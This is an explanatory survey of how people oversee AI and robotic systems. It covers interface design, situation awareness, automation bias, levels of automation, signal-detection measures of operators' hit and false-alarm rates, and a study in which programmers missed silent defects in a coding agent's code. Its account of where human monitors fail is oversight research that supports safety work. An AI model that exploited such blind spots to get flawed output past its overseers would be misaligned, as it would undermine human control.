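# Visualisation and interaction design for overseeing AI, data and robotics systems

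## What an operator needs from the interface to an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means watching it work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Most people who do this never see the system itself. A control-room engineer monitors a refinery through numbers and trend lines. A radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspect region and put a probability beside it. A remote assistant for driverless cars gets camera pictures and a request for help. A software developer supervising a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs over many steps) gets a long list of commands, most of which have already run. All of them are operators, people who watch an AI system or robot at work and can correct or stop it. The interface is everything through which an operator receives information from the system and acts on it, so the operator often has no way of knowing when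 it leaves something out.

The term "AI, data and robotics", or ADR, comes from European research policy. Five associations for big data, AI and robotics founded the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra) as the European Commission's private partner in a joint programme. *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics* puts the programme's budget at €2.6 billion. In Adra's research plan, *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2026) call for considerable effort on collaboration between people and machines.

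Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. The machine carries out the task, and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes, usually through a computer rather than by handling the plant or vehicle directly. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the concept in 1978. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The machine's share of the work can range from none to all of it, so researchers speak of levels of automation.

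### The chain from system state to intervention

For an intervention to do any good, quite a few things have to go right in a row:

1. The system is in some state that calls for action.
2. Sensors and software register that state and log it.
3. The interface displays what they registered.
4. The operator notices it.
5. The operator understands what it means and what will happen next.
6. The operator has a control that would help, and permission to use it.
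7. Enough time remains.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions for effective oversight into those for monitoring and those for intervention. Oversight can fail if any one of them is missing. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action is feasible at that moment. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. Cues that arrive late or are scattered across several systems weaken that evidence, however attentive the overseer is.

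Oversight often involves more than one person. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding, and a radiologist who spots a false alarm can overrule the tool for that patient. But no single scan will reveal a gradual fall in the tool's accuracy. A clinical safety officer with a dashboard of results from many patients is more likely to notice the decline, but is not present when a particular diagnosis is wrong, so the two need different displays. Gaube and colleagues worry most about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, so that everyone else believes someone is in control.

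If a warehouse robot stops and the operator's screen shows only "waiting", the operator has to guess whether a pallet is blocking the aisle or the software has lost track of the robot's position. If it's a pallet, the operator can wait a minute or send a colleague to move it. If the robot has lost its position, waiting won't help, and an order to continue could send it somewhere it should not go. When nearly every earlier "waiting" was caused by a pallet, the operator will assume this one was too, which seems reasonable.

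The data to tell the two apart may well exist. *VDA 5050 explained*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes a standard interface between automated guided vehicles and the software that manages the fleet. VDA (2026), the German car industry's association, published a version in March that specifies a message for the vehicle's state. TU Dresden's field list for such a message has separate entries for whether the vehicle has paused, which errors are active, what operating mode it is in, whether it has an initial position, and how good its current position estimate is. A designer who reduces all of that to "waiting" hides these differences from the operator. But the same list marks the whole position entry as optional, along with the quality score within it. If the vehicle never sends them, the information is missing before it reaches the display, and redesigning the screen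 won't restore it.

Besides an accurate screen, an operator needs controls that can fix the problem and enough time to use them. If the row reads "position lost" and the only buttons are "resume" and "cancel order", the operator knows what is wrong but cannot fix it. Even if the right button exists, the operator may not have time to use it when the robot has stopped on a crossing and a second vehicle is four seconds away.

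### Situation awareness and mental models

Psychologists call the part of the chain that lies in the operator's head situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls the engineer Mica Endsley's model of it the most widely adopted. The model has three levels, each dependent on the ones beneath it. They are perception (seeing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean) and projection (anticipating what comes next). For example, a plant operator reads a temperature, recognises that together with a falling pressure it means a leak, and predicts where the process will be in ten minutes if nobody acts.

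The warehouse operator perceives the word on the screen correctly but makes a mistake in comprehension ("a pallet is in the way"), which leads to a mistaken projection ("it will move shortly"). An operator who makes this mistake still feels well informed, so researchers have developed measures of situation awareness that do not rely on asking people whether they have it.

An operator gets from perception to comprehension by using a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. Situation awareness concerns a particular robot at a particular moment, whereas the operator carries a mental model from one robot and shift to the next. Someone who has learned that these robots lose their position whenever staff rearrange the shelving will interpret a "waiting" status differently on the morning after a rearrangement, and may be right to walk over and look.

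AI makes it harder for operators to form and keep a good mental model of the system they oversee. A valve generally behaves the same way from month to month, but an AI model's performance can drift as conditions diverge from its training data. Gaube and colleagues list this drift, along with probabilistic output and opaque inner workings, among the reasons AI is harder to oversee than older automation. Drift can make an operator's accurate mental model wrong even if the operator has not been careless.

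### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine, and designers still use its terms for them. The gulf of execution lies between what the person intends and the controls the machine offers. Designers bridge it by making the commands match the way the person thinks about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the machine and the person's goals, and designers bridge it with displays that people can easily perceive, interpret and compare with what they wanted.

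In their example, someone wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level. They can work out the rate by reading the meter several times and subtracting in their head. Displaying the rate directly removes that work. Even an accurate display can therefore leave a wide gulf between what it shows and what the person needs to know.

Oversight adds a harder case, in which what the screen shows differs from what is true. The person reading the water meter at least knows they have to subtract, whereas an operator who sees "Waiting" has no hint that anything is missing.

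Hutchins and colleagues also explain why people can go on liking a bad interface for years. With enough practice, a clumsy sequence of commands becomes automatic. They quote an expert user of a notoriously terse text editor who only has to think of deleting a word for their fingers to type the command. Practice has not narrowed the gulf between the user's intention and the commands, but it has taught the user to cross it. Experienced operators' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a screen is well designed, particularly for situations they have not practised.

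The more closely a designer fits an interface to the expected tasks, the less users can express through it outside those tasks. This is tolerable in a spreadsheet but awkward in oversight, because dealing with the unexpected is a large part of the operator's job.

### Relying on the machine when it is wrong

An operator with a decent display and mental model can still let errors through. Writers use several terms for this and do not always distinguish between them.

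Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or missing what it leaves out, instead of checking other evidence. A radiologist makes the first kind of error by confirming a bleed that is not there because the software marked one, and the second by overlooking a real bleed because the software marked nothing. Complacency affects monitoring more than decisions. The operator checks less and less because the system has been right for so long. Norman, writing about self-driving cars that need a person ready to take over, argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it learn to expect it to do its job. On that view, a system that failed every day would keep its operator alert, and reducing its failures to one a year could make that one failure worse.

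Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include inappropriate delegation and define overreliance as a behaviour. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to spot it. Trust is an attitude and does not always match behaviour. A person can distrust a system and still accept its answer because of a deadline. Some researchers explain overreliance by automation bias or complacency. Others point to the setting, such as an interface so smooth that nothing prompts users to check the output, or an organisation that treats AI output as authoritative.

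Underreliance matters just as much for design as overreliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A warning label that makes operators suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance but may help nobody, because operators will also reject good advice.

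These failures all happen on a particular occasion, but loss of familiarity with the task builds up over time. An operator who no longer does the work by hand loses track of what the process is currently doing and, over months and years, loses the skill to do the work. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this long-run dependence and deskilling from single acts of overreliance, but note that each can contribute to the other.

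### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation produces this loss. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to replace them, so automates everything that can be automated. The operator must then do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails, whether or not people are good at these tasks.

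Operators sometimes have to take over from the automation. A practised process operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few actions, and the output settles smoothly, whereas under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process too, and the unusual actions needed call for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

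Operators also lose their knowledge of a process when they stop controlling it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to build a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator called into a crisis by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

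Monitoring is arguably worse, although it looks easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the problem can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

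Bainbridge argues more generally that the operator's task is impossible. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job well. Nobody can check in real time that a faster machine, weighing more factors, is following its rules. At best, the operator can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what that verdict is worth. "Impossible" seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. For example, a developer who could not have written a program can still run it against a set of tests. Bainbridge's argument still holds where no such shortcut exists.

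Bainbridge's remedies depend mostly on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If failure takes seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When the time available is between these extremes, operators can practise a few responses on a simulator until they can perform them without thinking, though they cannot practise for faults that nobody has imagined. The best automated systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the most spending on training. If an operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even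 if this is less efficient.

*Ironies of Automation* also gives a reason to doubt that an interface should minimise mental effort, the aim Hutchins and colleagues set for it. Bainbridge cites memory research in which people remember best what they have had to think about, and speculates that operators may learn little from a display so clear that they don't need to think. If so, the display that works best in routine operation could leave operators least prepared for an unusual event.

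*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation. It observes that training, procedures and design often treat variability in human performance as a liability to control, although few of these measures would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge had seen a version of this problem in the control room, where companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

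Norman (1989) argues that the automation of the day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take control away from people, but it could not handle every abnormality or give the continual feedback that human colleagues routinely give one another. In the subtitle of the published version, *The "problem" of automation* (1990), Norman blames "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'". Designers should assume that errors will happen and keep the operator informed throughout, so that an operator who has to take over already knows what the system is doing.

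The two diagnoses are partly compatible. Continual feedback would fix the display and help the operator keep track of the current state of the process, but it would do much less for the manual skills of an operator who has not controlled the process in three years.

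## Design perspectives from human-computer interaction

Bainbridge and Norman wrote about operators overseeing existing automation. A designer starting from scratch must first decide which parts of the work the machine should do and how the operator will interact with it. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, offers several answers, which lead to noticeably different screens.

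### Dividing the work

The oldest approach is function allocation, which means dividing a job into functions and deciding how much of each to automate. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. For example, a radar system may gather and filter every aircraft track by itself while the controller makes all the decisions.

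For the choice of action they use a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
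9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Small differences on the screen can move a system along this scale. If the operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, the action is not carried out at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, though the only visible difference may be a countdown beside the button. From level 7 upwards, the operator cannot approve or veto the action beforehand, and the levels differ in whether the operator finds out about it.

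Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers choose a level of automation by first considering how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then considering how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be. Parasuraman and colleagues more readily accept extensive automation of the first two stages than of risky decisions.

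Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, allocate authority by risk alone. An AI system may handle data entry by itself and propose content-moderation decisions under human supervision, but with surgical robots it may only support the person who decides. They also require that human corrections take effect. A physician who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, not just press a "reject" button, and the system must then use the changed result.

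Sorting whole tasks by risk seems too coarse for some cases, since a routine task can contain a dangerous one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats the level of automation as one of several choices, along with when the machine has control and how much detail people can specify when directing it. A railway dispatcher might approve every change of route, or might set one rule for the afternoon, such as never delaying the airport train. Both arrangements keep a person in charge, but the second needs a screen for writing rules and previewing their effects.

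### Doing the work or delegating it

In a 1997 debate published as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes argued over whether people should operate software themselves or have it act for them. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. For example, someone looking for a house moves a price slider, and houses appear and disappear on a map as it moves. The software doesn't have to infer what the buyer wants. Shneiderman argued that people want predictable systems they can control, and that they should feel responsible for the result.

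Maes argued that there was too much information, changing too fast, for people to handle all of it by hand, and that many users had neither the training nor the wish to do so. She argued that an agent that learned their habits could do some of the work. Maes had already described an email agent that watched how its user sorted messages. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action when its confidence was above the lower threshold, and took the action itself when its confidence was above the higher one.

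Shneiderman and Maes were closer than the title suggests. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and control their agents, and saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation. They disagreed about how to use the screen. Shneiderman's approach fills it with the objects people are working on, so that an operator can notice something odd that no software has flagged. A designer who follows Maes gives more space to the agent's suggestions, actions and settings, which saves effort as long as the agent picks out the right things. In 1997 an agent's bad guess usually meant a misfiled message. An agent with access to a company's servers can do far more damage, which makes Shneiderman's concern about responsibility harder to dismiss, but it can also save people far more work.

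Mixed initiative is a compromise in which either the user or the software can take the lead. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. When LookOut could not work out the exact time, it could open the calendar at the likely week and leave the user to finish. This less specific action was more likely to be right and easier to correct. Horvitz also derived a threshold for when software should act, ask or do nothing.

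A mixed-initiative interface therefore needs to let either the operator or the software pick up half-finished work, and to provide a quick way to start or stop the software. For oversight, it also needs to show who currently has the lead. Otherwise the operator and the software may each wait for the other to act.

### Working jointly

Other researchers think design should start from how people coordinate, rather than from dividing up the work, because the parties to a shared task depend on each other throughout. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue that partners must be able to predict and redirect each other, and must share enough knowledge to interpret each other's signals. By this account, automation that acts competently but gives no sign of what it will do next is a poor partner.

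*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a design method with three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Each party must be able to see the other's relevant state, anticipate its actions and influence them. The designer lists the subtasks in a table and uses colours to mark how well each party can perform them and whether the other could help. The colours distinguish help that a subtask requires from help that would only make it more reliable or efficient.

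Suppose a robot usually recognises the valve it has to turn, but sometimes picks the wrong pipe. A designer using function allocation might give recognition to the robot because it is usually right. In Johnson and colleagues' table, the designer would also record that a person looking at the camera picture could make recognition more reliable. This is a reason to show the robot's chosen valve, with a marker the person can drag, before the robot reaches out. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* similarly treats people and AI as a joint cognitive system in which people participate actively instead of just receiving the AI's information.

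Shneiderman agrees with much of this but dislikes the talk of teams. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts human control and automation on separate axes, so a system can have high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it. Course slides from Politecnico di Torino explain the underlying distinction between automation, which carries out requirements that designers anticipated, and autonomy, which supports unanticipated goals and produces behaviour that emerges from new data. The slides associate words like "teammate" and "partner" with the belief that AI systems can set their own goals and monitor themselves. Shneiderman prefers powerful tools that continuously display what matters and let people reverse actions.

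The camera is a good example, but it makes the claim look stronger than it is, because the photographer and the camera control different things. If a dispatcher would send the express first and the software would send the local train first, only one choice can be carried out. The ten-level scale describes that single decision, while Shneiderman's two axes describe a whole system of many decisions, so the two frameworks conflict less than they appear to. A designer could use the axes to set the aim for the system and the scale to settle whether the person or the software has the final say in each decision.

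### Visual analytics

Researchers in visual analytics work on the related problem of making sense of more data than a person can look at. Software does part of the analysis and presents the result as an interactive picture. The analyst can filter it, look at the records behind it, change an assumption and run the analysis again. For example, the software might show a ranking of suspicious shipments on a map. An analyst who sees that one port dominates the list can check its records and perhaps find that they contain duplicates.

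In *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues apply this to military work. They focus mainly on tasks that people carry out with AI in a continuous dialogue, rather than delegate to it, with people keeping the authority to decide. They adopt both Shneiderman's human-centred AI and the language of human-machine teaming, which suggests that the dispute over the word "teammate" matters less to people building displays.

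Lavigne and colleagues' most concrete proposal is to monitor an organisation's AI models from its security operations centre, where staff watch its computers for attacks. AI detectors there often raise alerts that contain the suspicious indicator but no context, so operators can't tell what state the network is in. Developers need dashboards about training data and the model's internals, while operators need to see how a fault affects the organisation's work and whether incoming data have changed. Operators also need actions such as quarantining data or returning to an earlier model. To meet these needs, the paper draws on ecological interface design, which displays the goals and constraints of the work. It is a position paper and does not test whether operators catch more faults this way.

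The European ADR programme brings these fields together in its open-access book, *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Robotics* (2026). "Human-AI Interaction and Visualization Perspectives on ADR", by Kostiantyn Kucher, Magnus Bång and Jonas Lundberg, is listed last in the book's planned contents in Adra-e's *Report on ADR Awareness Centre activities and awareness day Period 2* (2025). It is in the part on future directions, which is meant to cover, among other things, the human factors of responsible deployment. Linköping University's page *Kostiantyn Kucher* lists a 2024 paper by the three with Magnus Nylin on symbols for starting communication between people and automation in real time. The page also lists Kucher's part in an EU project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic.

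### Eighteen guidelines and how far they help with errors

Designers who are short of time may want something more like a checklist. The best known is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* by Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019). They collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry guidance, public articles and research papers, then grouped and filtered them down to 20. Trying these on existing products left them with 18. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples of the guidelines being followed or broken in 20 popular products, and 11 experts reviewed the revised wording.

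| When it applies | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what it can do (1) and how well (2) |
| During use | Time its services to the context (3), show relevant information (4), match social norms (5), reduce social biases (6) |
| When it is wrong | Be easy to invoke (7), dismiss (8) and correct (9); limit its services or ask when unsure of the user's goal (10); make clear why it did what it did (11) |
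| Over time | Remember recent interactions (12), learn from the user (13), adapt cautiously (14), invite specific feedback (15), show the consequences of user actions (16), provide global controls (17), announce changes (18) |

Guidelines 1, 2, 11 and 18 bear most directly on noticing errors. Guidelines 1 and 2 help an operator know where to look. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to learn its strengths and limitations to use it well, and also wanted to know its design objective and training data. Following guideline 11 may reveal bad reasons behind a plausible answer. Guideline 18 matters because an update can suddenly make an operator's mental model out of date. Guideline 4 can help too, if the designer counts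 evidence against the AI's answer as relevant information.

The group of guidelines for when the system is wrong is less helpful than its name suggests, because people can dismiss or correct a bad answer only after they notice it. Noticing is often easy in the consumer products Amershi and colleagues studied. Someone who gets an unwanted song recommendation knows it immediately, but a radiologist who gets a wrong "no bleeding" result may not find out for days.

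The evaluation showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and apply them to a range of products, but it did not measure whether following them reduces errors. In later survey experiments by Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), people compared descriptions of products that followed or broke individual guidelines, and generally preferred those that followed them. These preferences, like operators' satisfaction with a familiar screen, are poor evidence of how well people can oversee a system.

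### Proposals for software agents

Since 2025 researchers have been adapting these ideas to software agents, which may take hundreds of steps on one request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand. At the second, the two work side by side. At the third, the agent leads but consults the user. At the fourth, the user only approves certain actions, and at the fifth, the user watches and can stop the agent. The level is a design decision, separate from the model's capability, so a company can limit a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy.

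The scale helps identify what kind of screen a product needs, but a single session can cover most of its levels. A developer may plan a change with a coding agent, leave the agent to work alone for an hour, then approve one command. The interface has to make clear each time control passes between them.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is closer to mixed initiative. The user and a web-browsing agent edit a plan together before the agent starts, and the user can take over the browser partway through and hand it back. The agent asks for approval before certain actions. In one test, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% when working alone to 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model given extra information about each task. The agent could therefore make use of help, but a real user often lacks the missing information, and the test could not show whether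 a person would notice a mistake that the agent did not ask about.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, ask where in the structure of expert work human authority must stay, instead of relying on someone to monitor the AI's behaviour. A designer could apply this to a legal drafting system by having the lawyer decide which claim to bring before the system drafts anything, so that the lawyer makes that decision rather than just approving it in a finished brief.

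### Two screens for the same railway

In *Toward a holistic framework for human-AI collaboration in safety-critical systems*, a chapter in the ADR book, Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2026) cover railways, power grids and air traffic. They argue that existing solutions each serve a single sector and that designers lack a framework for combining human expertise with AI across sectors. Railways are a convenient case for testing how much the choice of design perspective matters.

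Suppose that after a signal failure, an AI proposes sending a local train over a seven-kilometre freight line and holding an express for four minutes until the local is clear. The AI assumes that trains can run at 80 km/h on the freight line. But at noon a maintenance crew phoned the dispatcher to impose a limit of 30 km/h, which nobody has entered in the database. The local will take 14 minutes to cover the line instead of the expected time of about five, and the express will be stuck behind it.

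A designer using function allocation might automate the analysis fully and put the decision at level 5. The dispatcher sees one proposal, its predicted delay of 11 minutes compared with 26 if nobody acts, and buttons to accept or reject it. The screen is quick to read, which is what a dispatcher needs on most afternoons. But to catch this error, the dispatcher would have to remember the phone call unprompted and connect it with a proposal that includes no speeds.

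A designer using coactive design would notice that the AI is unreliable about temporary speed limits and that the dispatcher can help. The screen could show a time-distance graph that draws each train as a line across the stations and the proposed changes as dashed lines. A label next to the freight train's line would show the 80 km/h the AI assumed. If the dispatcher changed it to 30, the lines would move and the AI would look for another plan.

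The second screen seems better for this error, but I chose the error to suit it. The graph would not have helped if the AI had been wrong about the length of a platform and the designer had not thought to show platform lengths. The graph also takes longer to read, which could matter when a dozen proposals arrive in ten minutes. Function allocation is compatible with the graph, since the designer could have chosen level 3 and displayed several plans in detail. The four stages help the designer decide who should choose the route, but they don't identify which of the AI's assumptions the dispatcher might know to be false.

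### Evidence that could decide between them

The main disagreement is over how much of the work a person must take part in to oversee it. Maes's agents save attention by leaving people out of most of the work. Klein, Johnson and the visual analytics researchers want people involved as the work goes on, which requires their attention every day but lets them catch an occasional error.

The best evidence on that trade-off comes from research on levels of automation. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and lowered workload, but left people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. This supports keeping the dispatcher involved in choosing the route. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the same trade-off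 among trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Professional skill and a richer display might protect operators from effects seen in simpler laboratory tasks. If so, the details of the screen could matter more than the level of automation.

Researchers could test the two screens directly by giving working dispatchers the same re-routing AI behind both and planting errors in some of its proposals. Only some of the errors should involve assumptions that the graph displays. If all of them did, the test would show only whether the graph helps dispatchers catch errors that its designer anticipated. The researchers would count the bad proposals that dispatchers accepted and the good ones they rejected, and measure train delays at quiet and busy times. If dispatchers caught more errors with the graph on quiet afternoons but using it caused longer delays during major disruptions,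 the railway might need both screens and a rule for switching between them that dispatchers can follow under pressure.

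## How oversight is measured and what the law asks of it

The proposed railway test has to count how often dispatchers reject good proposals as well as how often they accept bad ones. If it counted only accepted bad proposals, a dispatcher who rejected everything would appear to make no errors, even though the railway would lose every good proposal.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues base their account of monitoring on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The signal is an error by the AI system. An operator scores a hit by flagging an error, a miss by letting one pass, and a false alarm by flagging a correct output. The hit rate is the share of errors that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

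Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives the operator some evidence of a fault. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The operator flags any output for which the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', measures how far apart the evidence from faulty and correct outputs lies for that operator. The criterion, written c, measures where the operator sets the cut-off.

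d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. An operator who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones flags both equally often and has a d' of 0. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the operator is inclined to flag them.

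Suppose a dispatcher flags 80% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones. z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. This dispatcher separates good from bad proposals fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting them.

Now suppose the railway adds a red banner telling dispatchers to check every proposal carefully. The hit rate rises to 90%, but there are too many false alarms to call the banner a success.

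| Screen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With a warning banner | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| With the AI's assumed speeds shown | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The banner has made dispatchers more willing to flag proposals, but no better at telling good ones from bad. Showing the assumed speeds gives them new evidence, so they catch more errors without rejecting more good proposals. Making dispatchers more willing to flag can still be worthwhile, depending on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. But both changes raise the hit rate, so a study that reports only hit rates cannot show the difference between them.

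These calculations need more data than many oversight studies collect. If a dispatcher catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If the dispatcher catches all 10, z is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the counts before calculating d'. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but also leads people to expect errors. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among faulty cases as among correct ones. If it doesn't, d' can change when only the cut-off has moved.

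### What other measures add and miss

Hit and false-alarm rates describe an operator's decisions but do not explain them, so researchers often measure situation awareness as well. The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. In the warehouse, the experimenter might ask which robots have stopped, why they stopped, and which of them will block an aisle in the next minute. An operator who had wrongly assumed that a pallet was in the way would get the second question wrong.

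SAGAT relies on memory, so an operator who knows where to look up a robot's position can score badly without being a bad supervisor. The questions can also teach people what to watch for. The method is mostly limited to simulators because it requires freezing the task, which isn't possible in a working warehouse.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to use, because after the task people just rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The usual score is understanding minus the difference between attention demanded and attention available. The operator who is sure about the pallet will give a high rating for understanding, since people cannot report what they don't know they missed. A demanding shift also lowers the score, even if the operator understood everything.

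NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload through six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It helps to show how demanding a display is to use. A low score can mean either that the display made checking easier or that the operator stopped checking, and researchers need the hit rate to tell which.

Time to detection matters wherever an operator has only seconds to act. But a missed error has no detection time, so the average leaves it out and can favour the worse screen. For example, a screen that helps people catch nine errors out of ten in an average of 40 seconds scores worse than one that lets them catch only the five easiest in an average of 15 seconds. The share of errors caught in time to act is a safer measure.

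Appropriate reliance comes closest to what most organisations want from oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the AI appropriately enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

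Good error detection does not guarantee synergy. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and an operator with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate reviews them all. The operator flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, then decides those 17 cases without the AI. If the operator gets 70% of them right, the total is about 93 correct answers, but if the operator gets only half right, it is 89.5, slightly worse than if nobody had checked. A test of appropriate reliance therefore has to score the final answers as well as the flags.

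It also helps to know what people would have decided without the AI. In many experiments, participants make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, so that researchers can see whether they changed their minds for the better. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

An experiment from October 2026 shows how far some of these measures can diverge. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising a coding agent. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they prompted and approved for long stretches without following what the AI was doing, and several noticed this only when something went wrong.

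In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used the agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements, which Dissanayake and colleagues call a silent defect. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

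For example, in one task the agent added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers whether the code was ready.

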